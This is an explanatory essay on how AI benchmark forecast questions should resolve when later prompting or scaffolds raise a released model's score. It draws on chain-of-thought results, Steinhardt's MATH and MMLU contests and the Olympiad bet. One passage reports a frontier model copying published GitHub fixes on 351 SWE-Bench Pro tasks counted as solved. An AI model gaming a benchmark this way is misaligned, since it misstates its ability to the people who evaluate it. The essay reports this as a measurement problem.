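# Which Score Should Settle an AI Benchmark Forecast When Later Prompting Raises an Old Model's Result

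## What a benchmark forecast predicts, and why the score can change after release

A benchmark is a fixed set of tasks with a scoring method, and researchers use it to compare AI systems. GSM8K, one of the best known, has a test set of 1,319 grade-school arithmetic word problems. A system's score is the percentage of problems on which its final number matches the answer key. The SWE-bench family is harder. Each task is an issue from a real software project, and the system writes a patch that counts as correct if it passes the project's tests. Developers report benchmark scores when they announce a new model, and outsiders read them as a sign of how fast AI is improving.

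People also forecast benchmark scores. A forecasting question pairs a claim about the future (say, that some AI system will score above 90% on a given benchmark by 30 June) with resolution criteria, a written rule for which outcome, reported by which source, settles the question. After the date passes, someone applies the rule and resolves the question to yes, no or a number. If the rule doesn't fit what happened, the platform can annul the question, and no forecasts on it count. In *Automating Forecasting Question Generation and Resolution for AI Evaluation*, Bosse, Mühlbacher and colleagues (2026) put the historical share of annulled questions on Metaculus, a large forecasting website, at about 8%. They built a system that writes such questions automatically, and an expert checked 100 of them by hand. Three needed annulling, two of them because the sources allowed by the criteria had not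 published the required data.

A benchmark question can fail when its allowed sources publish several correct figures for the same model, because someone then has to choose which one settles the question. A proper scoring rule gives forecasters the best expected score when they state their true probabilities. It doesn't help with this choice, because it rewards honesty about whichever figure the criteria select.

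### What a score depends on besides the model

A trained model is a very large file of numbers, called weights, which stay the same after release unless someone trains the model further. To get a score from the model, a tester has to write a prompt, decide how many attempts the model gets, perhaps give it tools, and extract an answer from the text it produces. These steps are part of elicitation, which is everything done to get a trained model to show its ability without training it further.

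Even prompts, the simplest part of a test setup, differ between testers. GPQA-Diamond is a simple benchmark of 198 multiple-choice science questions. *Why benchmarking is hard*, a guide from Epoch AI, a research group that runs benchmarks, compares four popular programs for running it. They use four different prompt templates, and their default settings for the randomness of the model's output range from 0 to 1. These differences have fairly little effect here. When Epoch AI varied the prompt and randomness for one of OpenAI's open models, the average score ranged from 74% to 80%, which is within the noise for so short a test. On simple tests, wording matters less for today's reasoning models than it did for the models of 2022.

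Routine settings can matter more. *Inference for Reasoning Models* (2026) describes how a limit on output length can cut off a response before it reaches its answer, and how two programs for extracting answers can give different scores to identical text. The computers that run the test can also affect the score. Anthropic found that infrastructure errors caused as many as 6% of tasks to fail in its own runs of Terminal-Bench 2.0, a test of command-line work. Its setup shut down any task that exceeded its resource limit, even briefly.

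The score also depends on the number of attempts allowed. Many coding results use pass@k, which counts a task as solved if any of k attempts is correct. If a model has a 30% chance of solving a task on each independent attempt, the chance that the task counts as solved is 30% under pass@1 and 1 − 0.7⁵, or about 83%, under pass@5, even though the model is the same.

For longer tasks, the most important choice is usually the scaffold (also called the harness), the code that prompts a model, runs its tools and selects among its outputs. In *Stop Comparing LLM Agents Without Disclosing the Harness*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) write a score as B(M, H), a function of the model M and the harness H. A forecasting question that specifies M but not H therefore leaves the score undetermined. In their clearest example, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 solved 45.9% of SWE-bench Pro tasks under a standard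 scaffold and 55.4% under Claude Code, Anthropic's own coding product. That 9.5-point gap is about twice the spread among the six leading models under the standard scaffold. In another example, automated rewriting of the harness raised the score of OpenAI's GPT-5.4 on Terminal-Bench 2 from 69.7% to 77.0%. Epoch AI reports that changing only the scaffold shifted SWE-bench Verified scores by up to 11 points for GPT-5 and up to 15 points for the Chinese model Kimi K2 Thinking.

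Not every benchmark shows a gap like that. Dan, Da and colleagues (2026) found in *SWE-Bench Pro V2* that, for models with downloadable weights, the scaffold changed the cost of a run more than its accuracy. Every system in their main comparison already solved more than 87% of the tasks, which left little room for improvement. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) measures how closely the rankings of the same models match under different scaffolds. On a scale where 1 is full agreement, the results ranged from 0.15 on a web-browsing benchmark to 0.85 on CORE-Bench Hard, though the low figure is very uncertain. The size of the problem depends on the benchmark, so a forecaster can't add a standard allowance for it.

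Tools can also raise a score by letting a model copy the answers. While preparing their revision of SWE-Bench Pro, Dan and colleagues found that one frontier model had copied published fixes word for word from the code-hosting site GitHub on 351 tasks counted as solved. With GitHub blocked, the model still solved 237 of them. The revision also cut the benchmark from 731 tasks to 642 and repaired 391 of the remaining tasks, so anyone writing a forecast question about SWE-Bench Pro now has to specify the version.

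### A worked example: "Let's think step by step"

The best-known case of a prompt changing a score comes from Kojima, Gu and colleagues (2022), in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners*. They mainly tested text-davinci-002, a version of OpenAI's GPT-3 that anyone could pay to use over the internet. They changed the text that came after the question, without training the model.

In the plain condition, the prompt held the problem and then a phrase inviting the answer at once. The new condition had two steps. The researchers first placed the sentence "Let's think step by step" after the problem and let the model write out its reasoning. They then fed the problem and the reasoning back in, added a phrase along the lines of "Therefore, the answer is", and took the first number that the model produced. They ran both conditions on GSM8K and on MultiArith, an easier set of 600 arithmetic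 problems, and compared them with prompts that contained worked examples:

| Prompt given to text-davinci-002 | MultiArith (%) | GSM8K (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Problem only | 17.7 | 10.4 |
| Eight solved examples, answers only | 33.8 | 15.6 |
| Problem plus "Let's think step by step" | 78.7 | 40.7 |
| Eight solved examples with their reasoning | 93.0 | 48.7 |

One added sentence multiplied the first score by 4.4 and the second by 3.9. Random sampling can't explain the increases, because the researchers had the model choose the most likely next word every time, which makes the results from prompts without examples repeatable.

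Reynolds and McDonell (2021) had already described the likely mechanism in *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. A model that must give its verdict in its first word has only a single pass through its network to work the problem out. If it writes intermediate steps first, it can use each step as input for the next. This fits the results for the three smallest models in the same commercial family, which stayed below 5% on MultiArith with or without the sentence, presumably because they could not produce usable reasoning. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, the sentence lowered text-davinci-002's score from 68.8% to 64.6%, partly because the model's reasoning sometimes led it to several answers at once.

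The exact wording of the prompt also mattered a lot. Kojima and colleagues tried sixteen sentences on MultiArith. "Let's think" alone gave 57.5%, and "Abrakadabra!" gave 15.5%. In November 2022, *Large Language Models Are Human-Level Prompt Engineers* reported that an automatic search had found a longer sentence with a similar meaning, which raised the scores further, to 82.0% on MultiArith and 43.0% on GSM8K. Using more computation on each problem also helped. For Google's much larger PaLM model, the step-by-step sentence raised the GSM8K score from 12.5% to 43.0%, and sampling 40 chains of reasoning per problem and taking the majority answer raised it to 70.1%.

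Each figure in the table can fairly be called text-davinci-002's score on MultiArith. Later work has raised the scores of many other released models in similar ways, by amounts that vary widely.

### Three dates

People arguing about a late score often confuse three dates: when the developer built the model, when somebody found the prompting method, and when somebody published the score.

OpenAI offered text-davinci-002 as its latest version of GPT-3 in March 2022, but step-by-step prompting was already in use by then. In 2020, users of the original GPT-3 had posted dialogues that walked it through mathematics problems in steps. In February 2021, Reynolds and McDonell published the prompt "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps". They demonstrated it on a small algebra problem and a verbal analogy but gave no benchmark score. Kojima and colleagues later tested the same prompt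 on MultiArith and got 72.2%. They began their experiments in April 2022 and published their paper in May.

With the original GPT-3, which dates from 2020, the model came first, then the method, then the score, which is the order people usually have in mind. Its largest version got 3.3% on MultiArith with the plain prompt, 19.0% with the step-by-step sentence and 44.3% with eight worked solutions. All of these runs came about two years after the model. The ability was there in 2020 in the sense that the weights did not change, but nobody could have found it in the benchmark results published that year.

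The 17.7% for text-davinci-002 comes from the same 2022 paper as the 78.7%, so it isn't a release-time score, meaning the score reported when a model is first published. Kojima and colleagues note that earlier work on step-by-step reasoning had not reported results for prompts without examples. The comparison cleanly isolates the effect of the method, but it doesn't show a published score rising later.

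### Which questions a late method can upset

Benchmark forecasting involves three kinds of question. A frontier question is about the best score by any AI system by a given date. A model-specific question is about the score of one named model, or of models built before a given date. A "when will" question is about the date on which some system first reaches a stated score.

For example, suppose a tester had published the plain-prompt score of 17.7% on the day text-davinci-002 came out, this was the only score on record for the model, and a forecasting question closed on 30 April 2022.

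| Date | Event | Published MultiArith score for text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|
| February 2021 | Reynolds and McDonell publish a step-by-step prompt | None: the model is not yet out |
| March 2022 | OpenAI releases the model | 17.7% (supposed) |
| 30 April 2022 | The question closes | 17.7% |
| May 2022 | Kojima and colleagues publish their result | 78.7% |

If the question was about a specific model, the late result of 78.7% makes it hard to settle. A forecaster who predicted 20% was nearly right if the question was about the published record, but off by almost 60 points if it was about what the model could do. Moving the closing date to the end of June would have clearly included the 78.7% result, but the same problem would have come up again in November, when the automatically found prompt appeared.

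Frontier questions are less affected by later prompting. An old model's new score counts automatically if it appears before the deadline, but it changes the answer only if it beats every other system. On GSM8K, the 40.7% score would have changed nothing, because PaLM had already reached 56.9% with worked examples. If a score that would have set the record comes out just after the question closes, forecasters who predicted a high number can fairly argue that the systems available at the deadline were good enough and the result just hadn't been published.

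A prompting method published after a model's release can make the answer to a "when will" question earlier, if the question is settled by when the model became available. Suppose a question asks when a language model will first reach 70% on MultiArith without worked examples or special training. On these results, the answer is May 2022 if the publication date counts, but March 2022 at the latest if the date a capable model became available counts. A forecaster who said "before May" would be wrong under the first reading and right under the second.

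### Four candidate rules

Question writers can settle the matter beforehand by choosing one of four rules. The figures show what each would give for text-davinci-002 on MultiArith, with the supposed timeline above:

- The deadline score is the best qualifying score published by the question's closing date: 17.7%.
- The best-elicited score is the highest score anyone has obtained from the model by any later method: 93.0% on the results given here.
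- The fixed-protocol score is the score obtained under a test procedure specified in advance: 33.8%, if the procedure called for eight solved examples with answers only.
- The best score within stated limits is the highest that any method reaches while keeping to bounds set beforehand, for instance on cost and date: 82.0%, if the bounds were no worked examples and publication by the end of 2022.

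## Settling on the score published by the deadline

Under the deadline rule, only scores published by the closing date count, so the 78.7% that Kojima and colleagues published for text-davinci-002 in May 2022 does not affect a question that closed in April.

The deadline score differs from the release-time score whenever somebody publishes a better result between the model's release and the closing date. The deadline rule therefore allows later prompting methods, as long as somebody publishes the result in time. It also favors older models in comparisons with newer ones, because people have had longer to raise their scores. A model released two years before the deadline has had far more outside testing than one released the week before. This hardly matters for a frontier question, where only the top score counts.

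The rule's main attraction is that two people who disagree about an AI system's ability can still agree on the answer. They find a document, check its date and read off a number. Metaculus compares resolution criteria to a legal contract, because if two careful readers reasonably understand a question differently, one of them will probably score poorly through no fault of their own. A dated publication leaves less room for differing interpretations than a claim about what a model could have done with better prompts.

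The published score is also quick to check. According to Metaculus' *Question Writing* guidelines, staff reject any question that would take them more than about 15 minutes to resolve, unless they think it important enough. They can find a published score in that time, but they can't re-run an old model with every newer scaffold. Because the answer doesn't depend on later discoveries, forecasters get their results soon after the deadline, and nobody loses points over a score that did not exist when the question closed.

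### Steinhardt's questions on MATH and MMLU

The best-documented use of the rule is a contest that Berkeley professor Jacob Steinhardt's research group set up in August 2021 on Hypermind, a platform that pays forecasters for accuracy. Forecasters predicted the best score on each of four benchmarks as of 30 June in 2022, 2023, 2024 and 2025, with a $5,000 prize pool for each benchmark. The two benchmarks that drew the most attention were MATH, which Steinhardt's group had built from 12,500 high-school mathematics competition problems, and MMLU, a set of multiple-choice exams in 57 subjects, from high-school to professional level. In July 2022 Metaculus opened matching questions on both.

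*AI Forecasting Two Years In* (Steinhardt, 2023) summarized the target as the "highest credibly claimed" accuracy of any machine-learning system by the deadline. Under the full wording, reproduced in *Forecasting ML Benchmarks in 2023* (Steinhardt, 2022), a score counted if it appeared in a published paper or through an AI company's official channels, such as its blog or a press release, even if the company had not released the model. On MATH, a model could write out its working before answering, and its developers could train it on anything except the test set. On MMLU, they could not train it specifically on data from the benchmark.

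The two questions also had different tie-breakers for doubtful cases: a named leaderboard for MMLU and Steinhardt's own judgement for MATH. Steinhardt was also forecasting the questions, and admitted that it was "perhaps a bit sketchy" to both forecast and judge. In its guidelines, Metaculus now tells writers not to give question authors this power.

| Question | Hypermind forecast (%) | Steinhardt's median forecast (%) | Result (%) |
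|---|---|---|---|
| MATH, 30 June 2022 | 12.7 | none | 50.3 |
| MMLU, 30 June 2022 | 57.1 | none | 67.5 |
| MATH, 30 June 2023 | 64.1 | 73 | 69.6 |
| MMLU, 30 June 2023 | 72.5 | 82 | 86.4 |

The forecasts for 2023 in the table date from July 2022. Both results for 2022 fell outside the range to which Hypermind's forecasters had given 90% probability. The miss on MATH was very large, with a forecast of 12.7% and a result of 50.3%. That result came from Minerva, a Google model for mathematics, and Google published it on 30 June 2022, the day of the deadline. If Google had published it a day later, the question would have settled at the previous record of about 7%, and the forecast would have been a little too high.

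A good part of Minerva's record score came from better elicitation, since majority voting over many sampled solutions added almost 17 points. Those points counted because they were in the paper that announced the model. If an outsider had found the same method a month later, the points would have counted only towards the 2023 question.

The results for 2023 were much closer to the forecasts. The MATH score fell at the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast (Steinhardt had given a 41% chance of a score that low or lower), and the MMLU score fell at the 66th. Steinhardt judged that the Metaculus crowd had done slightly better and that Hypermind's forecasts for MMLU had again been far too low. These comparisons depend on three decisions about which results to count.

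### Three decisions about what counted

OpenAI's GPT-4 held the MMLU record of 86.4%. OpenAI had put five example questions in the prompt but had not used the newer step-by-step prompting methods, which were public and had already raised scores on other benchmarks. Steinhardt thought several improvements would probably have raised GPT-4's score, and pointed to a video describing them. But nobody had formally documented them for MMLU, so the record remained 86.4%.

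This decision follows directly from the wording, since a video by an outsider is neither a paper nor a company announcement. To settle on anything higher, Steinhardt would have had to accept an informal result or guess at a number. Steinhardt still believed that the model could do better than the score used to settle the question. One lesson Steinhardt drew for future forecasts was that an obvious improvement can be public and still go unused because nobody has got around to it.

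The record on MATH came from OpenAI's paper "Let's Verify Step by Step", which reported 69.6% for a version of GPT-4 trained further on mathematics. The paper also reported a method for choosing among many candidate solutions that scored about ten points higher than majority voting. Steinhardt disqualified those ten points because OpenAI had trained the method on data that the question did not allow. The question barred only the test set (5,000 of the 12,500 problems, according to Epoch AI's *MATH Level 5*), so the data presumably came from there.

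Here, unlike with GPT-4 on MMLU, a higher score had been published before the deadline. A looser training rule would have raised the answer to nearly 80%, moving it from the 41st percentile of Steinhardt's forecast to roughly the 70th. The rule therefore needs to define which scores are eligible as well as set a publication date. In this case the definition was clear enough that the decision caused no argument.

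The third case did cause a disagreement. In August 2023 a paper reported that GPT-4 Code Interpreter, which can write and run programs, scored 84.3% on MATH. This was too late for the 2023 question, but the 2024 and 2025 questions were still open. When a reader mentioned the result under Steinhardt's write-up, the reply was that scores obtained with calculators or scripts did not count. Somebody objected that nothing in the Metaculus question ruled them out. One of the people who had collected human scores on MATH then pointed to an early 2022 comment under a different Metaculus question about MATH, and conceded that Steinhardt's question might not contain the restriction.

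The commenter who wanted to ban tools argued that they change what MATH measures. Some competition problems have only about a thousand possible answers, so a short script can try them all, and a model that writes the script hasn't shown that it can solve the problem. The people who took the test for comparison also had no calculators. The same commenter would allow calculators on MMLU, since many of the exams behind it permit them. An opponent argued that calculators should count, given the benchmark's ultimate purpose, and that a neural network could in principle contain a calculator in its own weights. The reply was that exams ban calculators but allow mental arithmetic.

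Both sides argued about what MATH ought to measure, but forecasters needed to know what the question allowed. On that point the evidence favours the objector. The written criteria did not mention tools, and Steinhardt treated calculators as a likely source of progress in his own July 2022 forecast. He estimated that calculation errors lowered Minerva's score by about 15 points, called them "probably fairly easy to fix", and gave a roughly 50% chance that someone would try a calculator if at least one company published a paper on mathematics that year. A ban on tools would have ruled out an improvement his forecast relied on.

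Metaculus policy supports the same conclusion. Staff follow the written criteria wherever they can, and those criteria override even the background information on the question's own page. A comment under another question would carry even less weight. Staff can clarify a question while it is open, but they prefer to do so early, or when they can add detail without changing the meaning much. Adding a ban on tools a year after forecasting began would have been hard to defend under that policy.

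Later models made the dispute less important. In *What will be the best accuracy score on the MATH dataset*, Barnett (2021) asked for the highest score reached by the start of 2025, and Metaculus settled that question at 94.8%. OpenAI announced a score of about 95% for its o1 model in September 2024, well above the 84.3%. The final crowd forecast was 95%, but this is weak evidence of foresight because forecasters could still update their predictions months after the o1 announcement.

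Even under this rule, questions can resolve late. Metaculus had two questions that matched the Hypermind contest, *What will be state-of-the-art performance on the MATH dataset* (2022) and *What will be state-of-the-art accuracy on the Massive Multitask dataset* (2022). Forecasting on both closed on 29 June 2025. Metaculus had scheduled the MMLU question to resolve the next day and the MATH question two months later, but both were still unresolved that autumn.

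### Predicting publication as well as ability

A score counts under the deadline rule only if somebody runs the test and publishes the result. So if a question asks whether any system will reach some threshold, and published claims are accurate, the probability of a yes is

P(yes) = P(a capable system exists) × P(someone publishes a qualifying score, given that it exists).

Suppose a forecaster is 90% sure that a capable system will exist, and thinks there is a 70% chance that someone will then test it and publish the result in time. Their forecast should be 63%. Anyone who reads that as a forecast of ability will think the forecaster is much more sceptical about AI than they are.

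Steinhardt's forecast for MATH applies this reasoning, partly by modeling how often papers appear. Steinhardt counted six record-setting language-model papers since the start of 2019, or about 1.7 a year. If such papers arrive at random at a constant rate, the chance of none in a given year is e^(−1.7), or 18%. Steinhardt guessed a rate of 1.1 a year for papers aimed at mathematics, which gives a 33% chance of none. A year without one kind of paper is probably related to a year without the other, and the developers of a new model might not test it on MATH. Taking all this into account, Steinhardt estimated a 12% chance of no significant progress on the benchmark.

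The MMLU forecast shows an even clearer gap between ability and the published record. In July 2022 the record was 67.5%, held by DeepMind's Chinchilla. On the 19 science and mathematics subjects, Minerva scored 75.0% and Chinchilla 54.9%. Using Minerva on those subjects and Chinchilla on the other 38 would have added (75.0 − 54.9) × 19/57, or 6.7 points, for a total of 74.2%. Steinhardt wrote that performance was in some sense already at that level, but nobody had published such a system, so the record was still 67.5%. He thought it about 65% likely that some organisation would combine the two models' strengths within the year.

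A survey of forecasts about AI in 2025 had the same problem with less popular benchmarks. *AI 2025 Forecasts* (Binksmith, Dean and Lifland, 2025) describes how AI Digest, a website that explains AI developments, collected predictions from 421 people between 30 November 2024 and 20 January 2025. One question asked for the best score by the end of 2025 on Cybench, a set of 40 tasks from professional hacking competitions. The organisers told respondents that the best score so far was 35%, not knowing that the US government's AI Safety Institute had already measured OpenAI's o1 at 45%.

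The median forecast for Cybench was 62%, and the result was 82%. The low starting figure may have contributed to the miss, since many people forecast by extending a trend from the current record. Epoch AI, which analysed the survey, found another cause in explanations from a few dozen respondents. Many of them expected AI companies not to publicise high scores on a hacking test, because such scores would bring more scrutiny. This mistaken expectation accounts for part of the 20-point miss, but the forecasts alone are not enough to tell how much.

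The close match between forecast and result on RE-Bench, a set of seven machine-learning engineering problems, is weak evidence that the forecasters understood how fast AI systems were improving. The median forecast was 1.1 and the survey settled on 1.13, on a scale where the starting code scores 0 and an expert's solution scores 1. But the 1.13 came from one model, Google's Gemini 3 Pro, on only five of the problems, although the question had asked about all seven. Epoch AI thinks it plausible that Claude Opus 4.5 or GPT-5.2 would have scored higher if anyone had tested them, in which case the forecasters underestimated progress.

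The score published by the deadline is a reasonable stand-in for ability if every developer reports the benchmark, but a poor one if few people run it. Anthropic often puts SWE-bench Verified first when it announces a new model, so a strong system is unlikely to go untested on it for long. RE-Bench takes more work to run, and fewer people test models on it.

When a forecast settles on the published score, a company can know the answer months before the public does, and the people who know it often aren't free to forecast. A participant in Hypermind's contest sat out the MMLU question after learning GPT-4's result many months before publication. In the comments on Steinhardt's write-up, one reader replied that forecasting markets should welcome inside information because it makes them more accurate. Another answered that people who receive a company's secrets have a duty not to reveal them,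 through a market or in any other way.

### Re-opening a settled question

The deadline rule excludes later results, but the person settling the question may still miss a result published in time. The AI Digest survey first put the best 2025 score on OSWorld, a test of everyday computer tasks, at 66.3%. The figure was corrected to 72.6% after Epoch AI had written up the results. The median forecast was 60%, so the correction doubled the error from 6.3 points to 12.6.

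Such a correction follows the rule only if the higher score was public by 31 December 2025, in which case the first answer was a mistake. If the score first appeared in January, counting it means using a different rule from the one forecasters agreed to.

Metaculus uses the same cutoff. Its staff may settle a question again when they discover that the first resolution was wrong "given the information available at the time". Suppose a Metaculus question had asked for the best Cybench score by the end of 2024, and staff had settled it at 35%. They would have grounds to correct the answer if the government's 45% was public by then, but not if someone discovered a better prompt for o1 in 2025. The policy leaves the decision to staff, and complaints about a settled question need stronger evidence if nobody raised the problem while forecasting was open.

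A question's rules can also allow its settlement to be corrected. Metaculus gives the example of an election question that settles on the first reported winner and changes if the final count disagrees. Similarly, a benchmark question could settle provisionally at the deadline and give people, say, a month to report scores that were public by then. This takes little effort and would catch overlooked results, but it would not help if nobody had run the test before the deadline.

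If the evidence can't support any answer, staff can resolve the question as ambiguous or annul it, and neither outcome is scored. They resolve it as ambiguous when the facts are unclear, for instance when an expected data source has disappeared, and annul it when the facts are clear but the question doesn't fit them. The calculator dispute belongs in the second group, because the question was unclear but everyone agreed that GPT-4 Code Interpreter had scored 84.3%.

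Re-opening can also lower an answer. Traders in the Manifold prediction market *What will be the best performance on FrontierMath by December 31st 2025* discussed an earlier market that had settled above 30% on this very hard mathematics benchmark. The earlier market had relied on the 32% that OpenAI announced, a score obtained with OpenAI's internal scaffold. The new market took AI Digest as its source, and one trader pointed out that if AI Digest rejected OpenAI's number, the earlier market would probably have to be undone. The choice of publisher can matter a lot on this benchmark. Epoch AI notes that respondents to the survey started from OpenAI's figure of about 25% for its o3 model, whereas the highest score in Epoch AI's own tests of o3 was about 18.7%. The survey's final answer, 40.7%, came from Epoch AI's tests, so forecasters who extended a trend from OpenAI's figure were mixing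 two series of measurements.

### First release or revised data

Economists have dealt with a similar problem for decades. Government statisticians publish a first figure for a quarter's economic growth within weeks, revise it twice over the next two months, revise the last three years' figures every July, and make a larger revision about every five years. Anyone checking a growth forecast's accuracy has to decide which of these figures to compare it with.

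Whether a forecast counts as correct can depend on which published figure is used to settle it. Stark and Croushore (2001), in *Forecasting with a Real-Time Data Set for Macroeconomists*, trace the revisions to annualised US output growth for the first quarter of 1977. The figure was first released as 5.2%, rose to 7.5% by August 1977 and 9.6% by February 1981, fell to 5.6% by February 1986, and stood at 5.0% in May 2000. A forecast of 5% would have been nearly right against the first release, 4.6 points too low against the 1981 figure, and exactly right against the 2000 figure.

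Stark and Croushore compiled the data available at each past date because they thought economists were comparing forecasts unfairly. Croushore (2005), in *Forecasting with Real-Time Macroeconomic Data*, recalls that researchers kept presenting new forecasting models that supposedly beat the Survey of Professional Forecasters, the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia's quarterly poll of economists. The researchers had tested their models on data that statisticians had since revised many times, while the economists in the survey had used the figures available at the time. Stark and Croushore found that revised data could make forecast errors look deceptively small. They concluded that a new model should be compared with old forecasts only on the data available when those forecasts were made, and that judging survey forecasts by the latest data is questionable.

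Croushore's best illustration is an official index meant to warn of recessions. In September 1974, ten months after a US recession had begun, the index still showed no sign of one. The Commerce Department then changed how it calculated the index, and the version published in 1989 shows a clear warning for the same months. Someone who looked only at the later version would think forecasters in 1973 had ignored an obvious signal. Similarly, a prompting method found in 2022 can mislead people about what could have been known in 2020.

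This reasoning partly supports the deadline rule, because it protects forecasters from hindsight. But it is mostly about the data that go into a forecast, and it leaves open which figure to treat as the outcome. The Philadelphia Fed's *Realistic Evaluation of Real-Time Forecasts in the Survey of Professional Forecasters* reports accuracy against several versions of the historical data. The bank's *Forecast Error Statistics for the Survey of Professional Forecasters* give five alternative outcomes for each forecast and let users choose which one to subtract the forecast from. Researchers can report errors against all five, but a forecasting contest with prize money has to pick one.

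In economics, there is a good case for using the revised figure, because later data generally rest on more complete sources and so usually give a better estimate of what happened. But the five-yearly revisions can change definitions as well as data, so the new figure may measure something slightly different from what the forecaster predicted. Benchmarks have the same problem. OSWorld's maintainers changed most of its tasks in July 2025, midway through the survey's forecasting year, which makes scores from before and after hard to compare.

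The comparison fails because GDP revisions go both ways, as the 1977 figures show, while new results can't lower a best score. Some GDP revisions are partly predictable, but a forecaster in 1977 could not have assumed that later figures would be higher, so a later cut-off might have helped either the optimists or the pessimists. A best score is the highest qualifying result so far, and it falls only if someone throws a result out, as the Manifold traders considered doing. Otherwise, if a later cut-off changes the answer to a benchmark question, it favours the people who forecast high numbers.

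GDP revisions also follow a schedule. Someone who writes a question about economic growth can settle it on the third published estimate and know roughly when that will appear. Nobody re-tests old AI models on a schedule, so a later cut-off doesn't guarantee that anyone will have looked for a better score by then.

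## Counting whatever a model is later shown to do

The best-elicited rule sets no deadline for results, so a March 2022 forecast of text-davinci-002's score on MultiArith would settle on 93.0%, a figure nobody had published then. People who favour the rule think a later result can show what the model could already do when forecasting closed.

### The argument from existence

Let B(M, H) again be the score of a model M under a harness H, and let H now include every detail of the setup, down to the wording of the prompt. The argument has three premises:

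1. "The model can score x" means that some way of using the model yields x. In symbols, there is an H for which B(M, H) ≥ x.
2. A failed attempt shows that one particular H doesn't yield x. It doesn't refute the claim that some other H does.
3. The weights stay the same after release, so a method that yields x two years later would also have yielded x on the first day.

If all three hold, a later success shows that the model had the ability at release, and every published score is a lower bound on what it can do.

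This definition of "can" fits how people talk about machines. A car can reach 200 km/h even if none of its owners has driven it that fast. But people also limit how much help counts. If a teacher moves a child's fingers over the keys, nobody says the child can play the sonata. The definition includes no such limit, and most disputes about the rule concern where to set one.

Failed attempts to elicit an ability are evidence against it, but they don't disprove it. One forecaster, quoted on the blog Astral Codex Ten, spent a couple of days trying to make GPT-4 describe the first Harry Potter story with most of its main events and at least half of the causal links between them. The forecaster ended up sure that "either GPT4 can't do it or I'm too stupid to make it work". Strictly, the failures can't establish more than that. The forecaster also concluded that GPT-4 had a very weak grasp of causality,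 which is a fair inference only if a good prompt would have been easy to find.

The premise about weights can fail too. A company can update a hosted model without changing its name, and a scaffold built years later may call a newer model or a search engine that returns the answers. A high score from such a setup is weak evidence of what the original model could do on release day.

Even if every premise holds, the argument supports the rule only for questions about what a model can do. Steinhardt's forecasters instead predicted the best credibly claimed score, so a better prompt for GPT-4 found in 2024 would not make their 2023 forecasts wrong.

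People who plan for risks often need to know what a model could eventually be made to do. A company deciding whether to let anyone download a model's weights has to consider what strangers might get the model to do over the following years, because it can't take the weights back. Ryan Greenblatt, a researcher at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, argues in *Getting 50% (SoTA) on ARC-AGI with GPT-4o* (2024) that even very expensive methods are useful as advance warning. If a method can do a task at ten times the cost of human labour, it will probably cost far less within a few years. The company has to decide before anyone knows the highest score the model will reach, so it has to rely on a forecast of that score.

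### The Olympiad bet

In November 2021, the AI risk researchers Paul Christiano and Eliezer Yudkowsky disagreed about how soon an AI would be able to win a gold medal at the International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the yearly contest for school students, and tried to bet on it. They started from the IMO Grand Challenge, which asked for an AI that wins gold under contest conditions and required its makers to open-source it before the first day. Yudkowsky called this requirement a "foolish little real-world obstacle" that could stop people from judging the claim true "even where the technical capability exists". He gave at least a 16% chance that the technical capability would exist by the end of 2025. Christiano gave an 8% chance that, in some year from 2022 to 2025, an AI built before the contest would win gold.

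In *IMO challenge bet with Eliezer* (2022), Christiano measured the stakes in bits. Each bit doubles the weight an observer gives one forecaster relative to the other. If an AI won gold, Yudkowsky would earn log₂(16/8) = 1 bit. If no AI did, Christiano would earn log₂(92/84), or about an eighth of a bit.

The two men's wordings describe different events. Suppose a company built a model in June 2025, the model failed at the Olympiad in July, and in November the company found a scaffold that let the same weights solve the same problems. Under Yudkowsky's wording, the technical capability existed by the end of 2025, and under the existence argument it existed in June. But the complete system, including the scaffold, did not exist before the contest.

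In a comment on Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad*, a market linked to the bet, Christiano allowed almost any elicitation as long as the developer settled on it before seeing the problems. The developer had to write the software, set up the computers and choose the settings before the contest. It then got 4.5 hours for each day's problems, as human contestants do. The developer couldn't enter a hundred systems, or run one system a hundred times, and report whichever won gold. It could split its computing power among a hundred approaches within a single attempt if the system used an automatic rule to choose between them.

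He also said he would have raised his forecast from 8% to about 10% if developers could keep trying the 2025 problems until the end of the year. His probability would have been "much much higher" if they could try any past Olympiad at any time.

Early in 2025, traders on Manifold disagreed about whether results on past Olympiad problems should count. One wanted to count a gold-medal score by OpenAI's o3-mini on the 2024 Olympiad, provided OpenAI confirmed that the model hadn't seen the problems. Another replied that the bet required an AI built before the contest. A third pointed out that a model trained after a contest could have both the problems and the solutions in its training data. Christiano ruled that by then only the 2025 contest counted. Another trader worried that by December new models would have trained on the July problems, and that a company might say it had filtered them out,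 "as if this was possible to do reliably".

None of this decided the market, which was to settle on yes if either Christiano or Yudkowsky acknowledged a success. After the July 2025 contest, Google and OpenAI both announced experimental language models that had solved five of the six problems, just enough for gold. Christiano, who had promised to judge by the narrower wording, confirmed a success, and the market settled on yes. Neither company had open-sourced its model, so these results would not have met the Grand Challenge's open-source requirement. Epoch AI's *We didn’t learn much from the IMO* (2025) adds that the five solved problems happened to be no harder than ones AI systems could already solve. If so, AI systems probably had this ability before the contest.

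### Asking for an opinion, or for a prompt

A model may have an ability that nobody ever builds the scaffold to show. Jacob Pfau, an AI researcher, wrote a fallback for this case into the Manifold market *Will pre-2026 AI out-forecast the Metaculus community?* The market settles on yes if an AI system, with any amount of scaffolding, beats the Metaculus community's forecasts before 2026. If none does, and nobody publishes a negative result in the last quarter of 2025, the market settles at Pfau's probability that one engineer with four months could get a pre-2026 AI to achieve a better average Brier score (the squared gap between forecast and outcome) than the community on all of Metaculus's yes-or-no questions. Pfau promised not to trade in the market.

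The fallback addresses one Manifold trader's worry that such a system might be possible but that nobody might build it. It also limits the effort allowed, which the bare existence argument does not. Pfau let the engineer train the model further, so the question covers more than elicitation. The fallback would no longer apply if someone published a failed attempt late in 2025, so failed attempts count for more than they do under the existence argument.

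The drawback is that traders have to predict one person's opinion. If Pfau settled on 70%, the market would pay 70% of the full payout for a yes, and nobody could show that 50% was the right figure. Someone who thinks Pfau is mistaken about AI should still trade on what Pfau will think.

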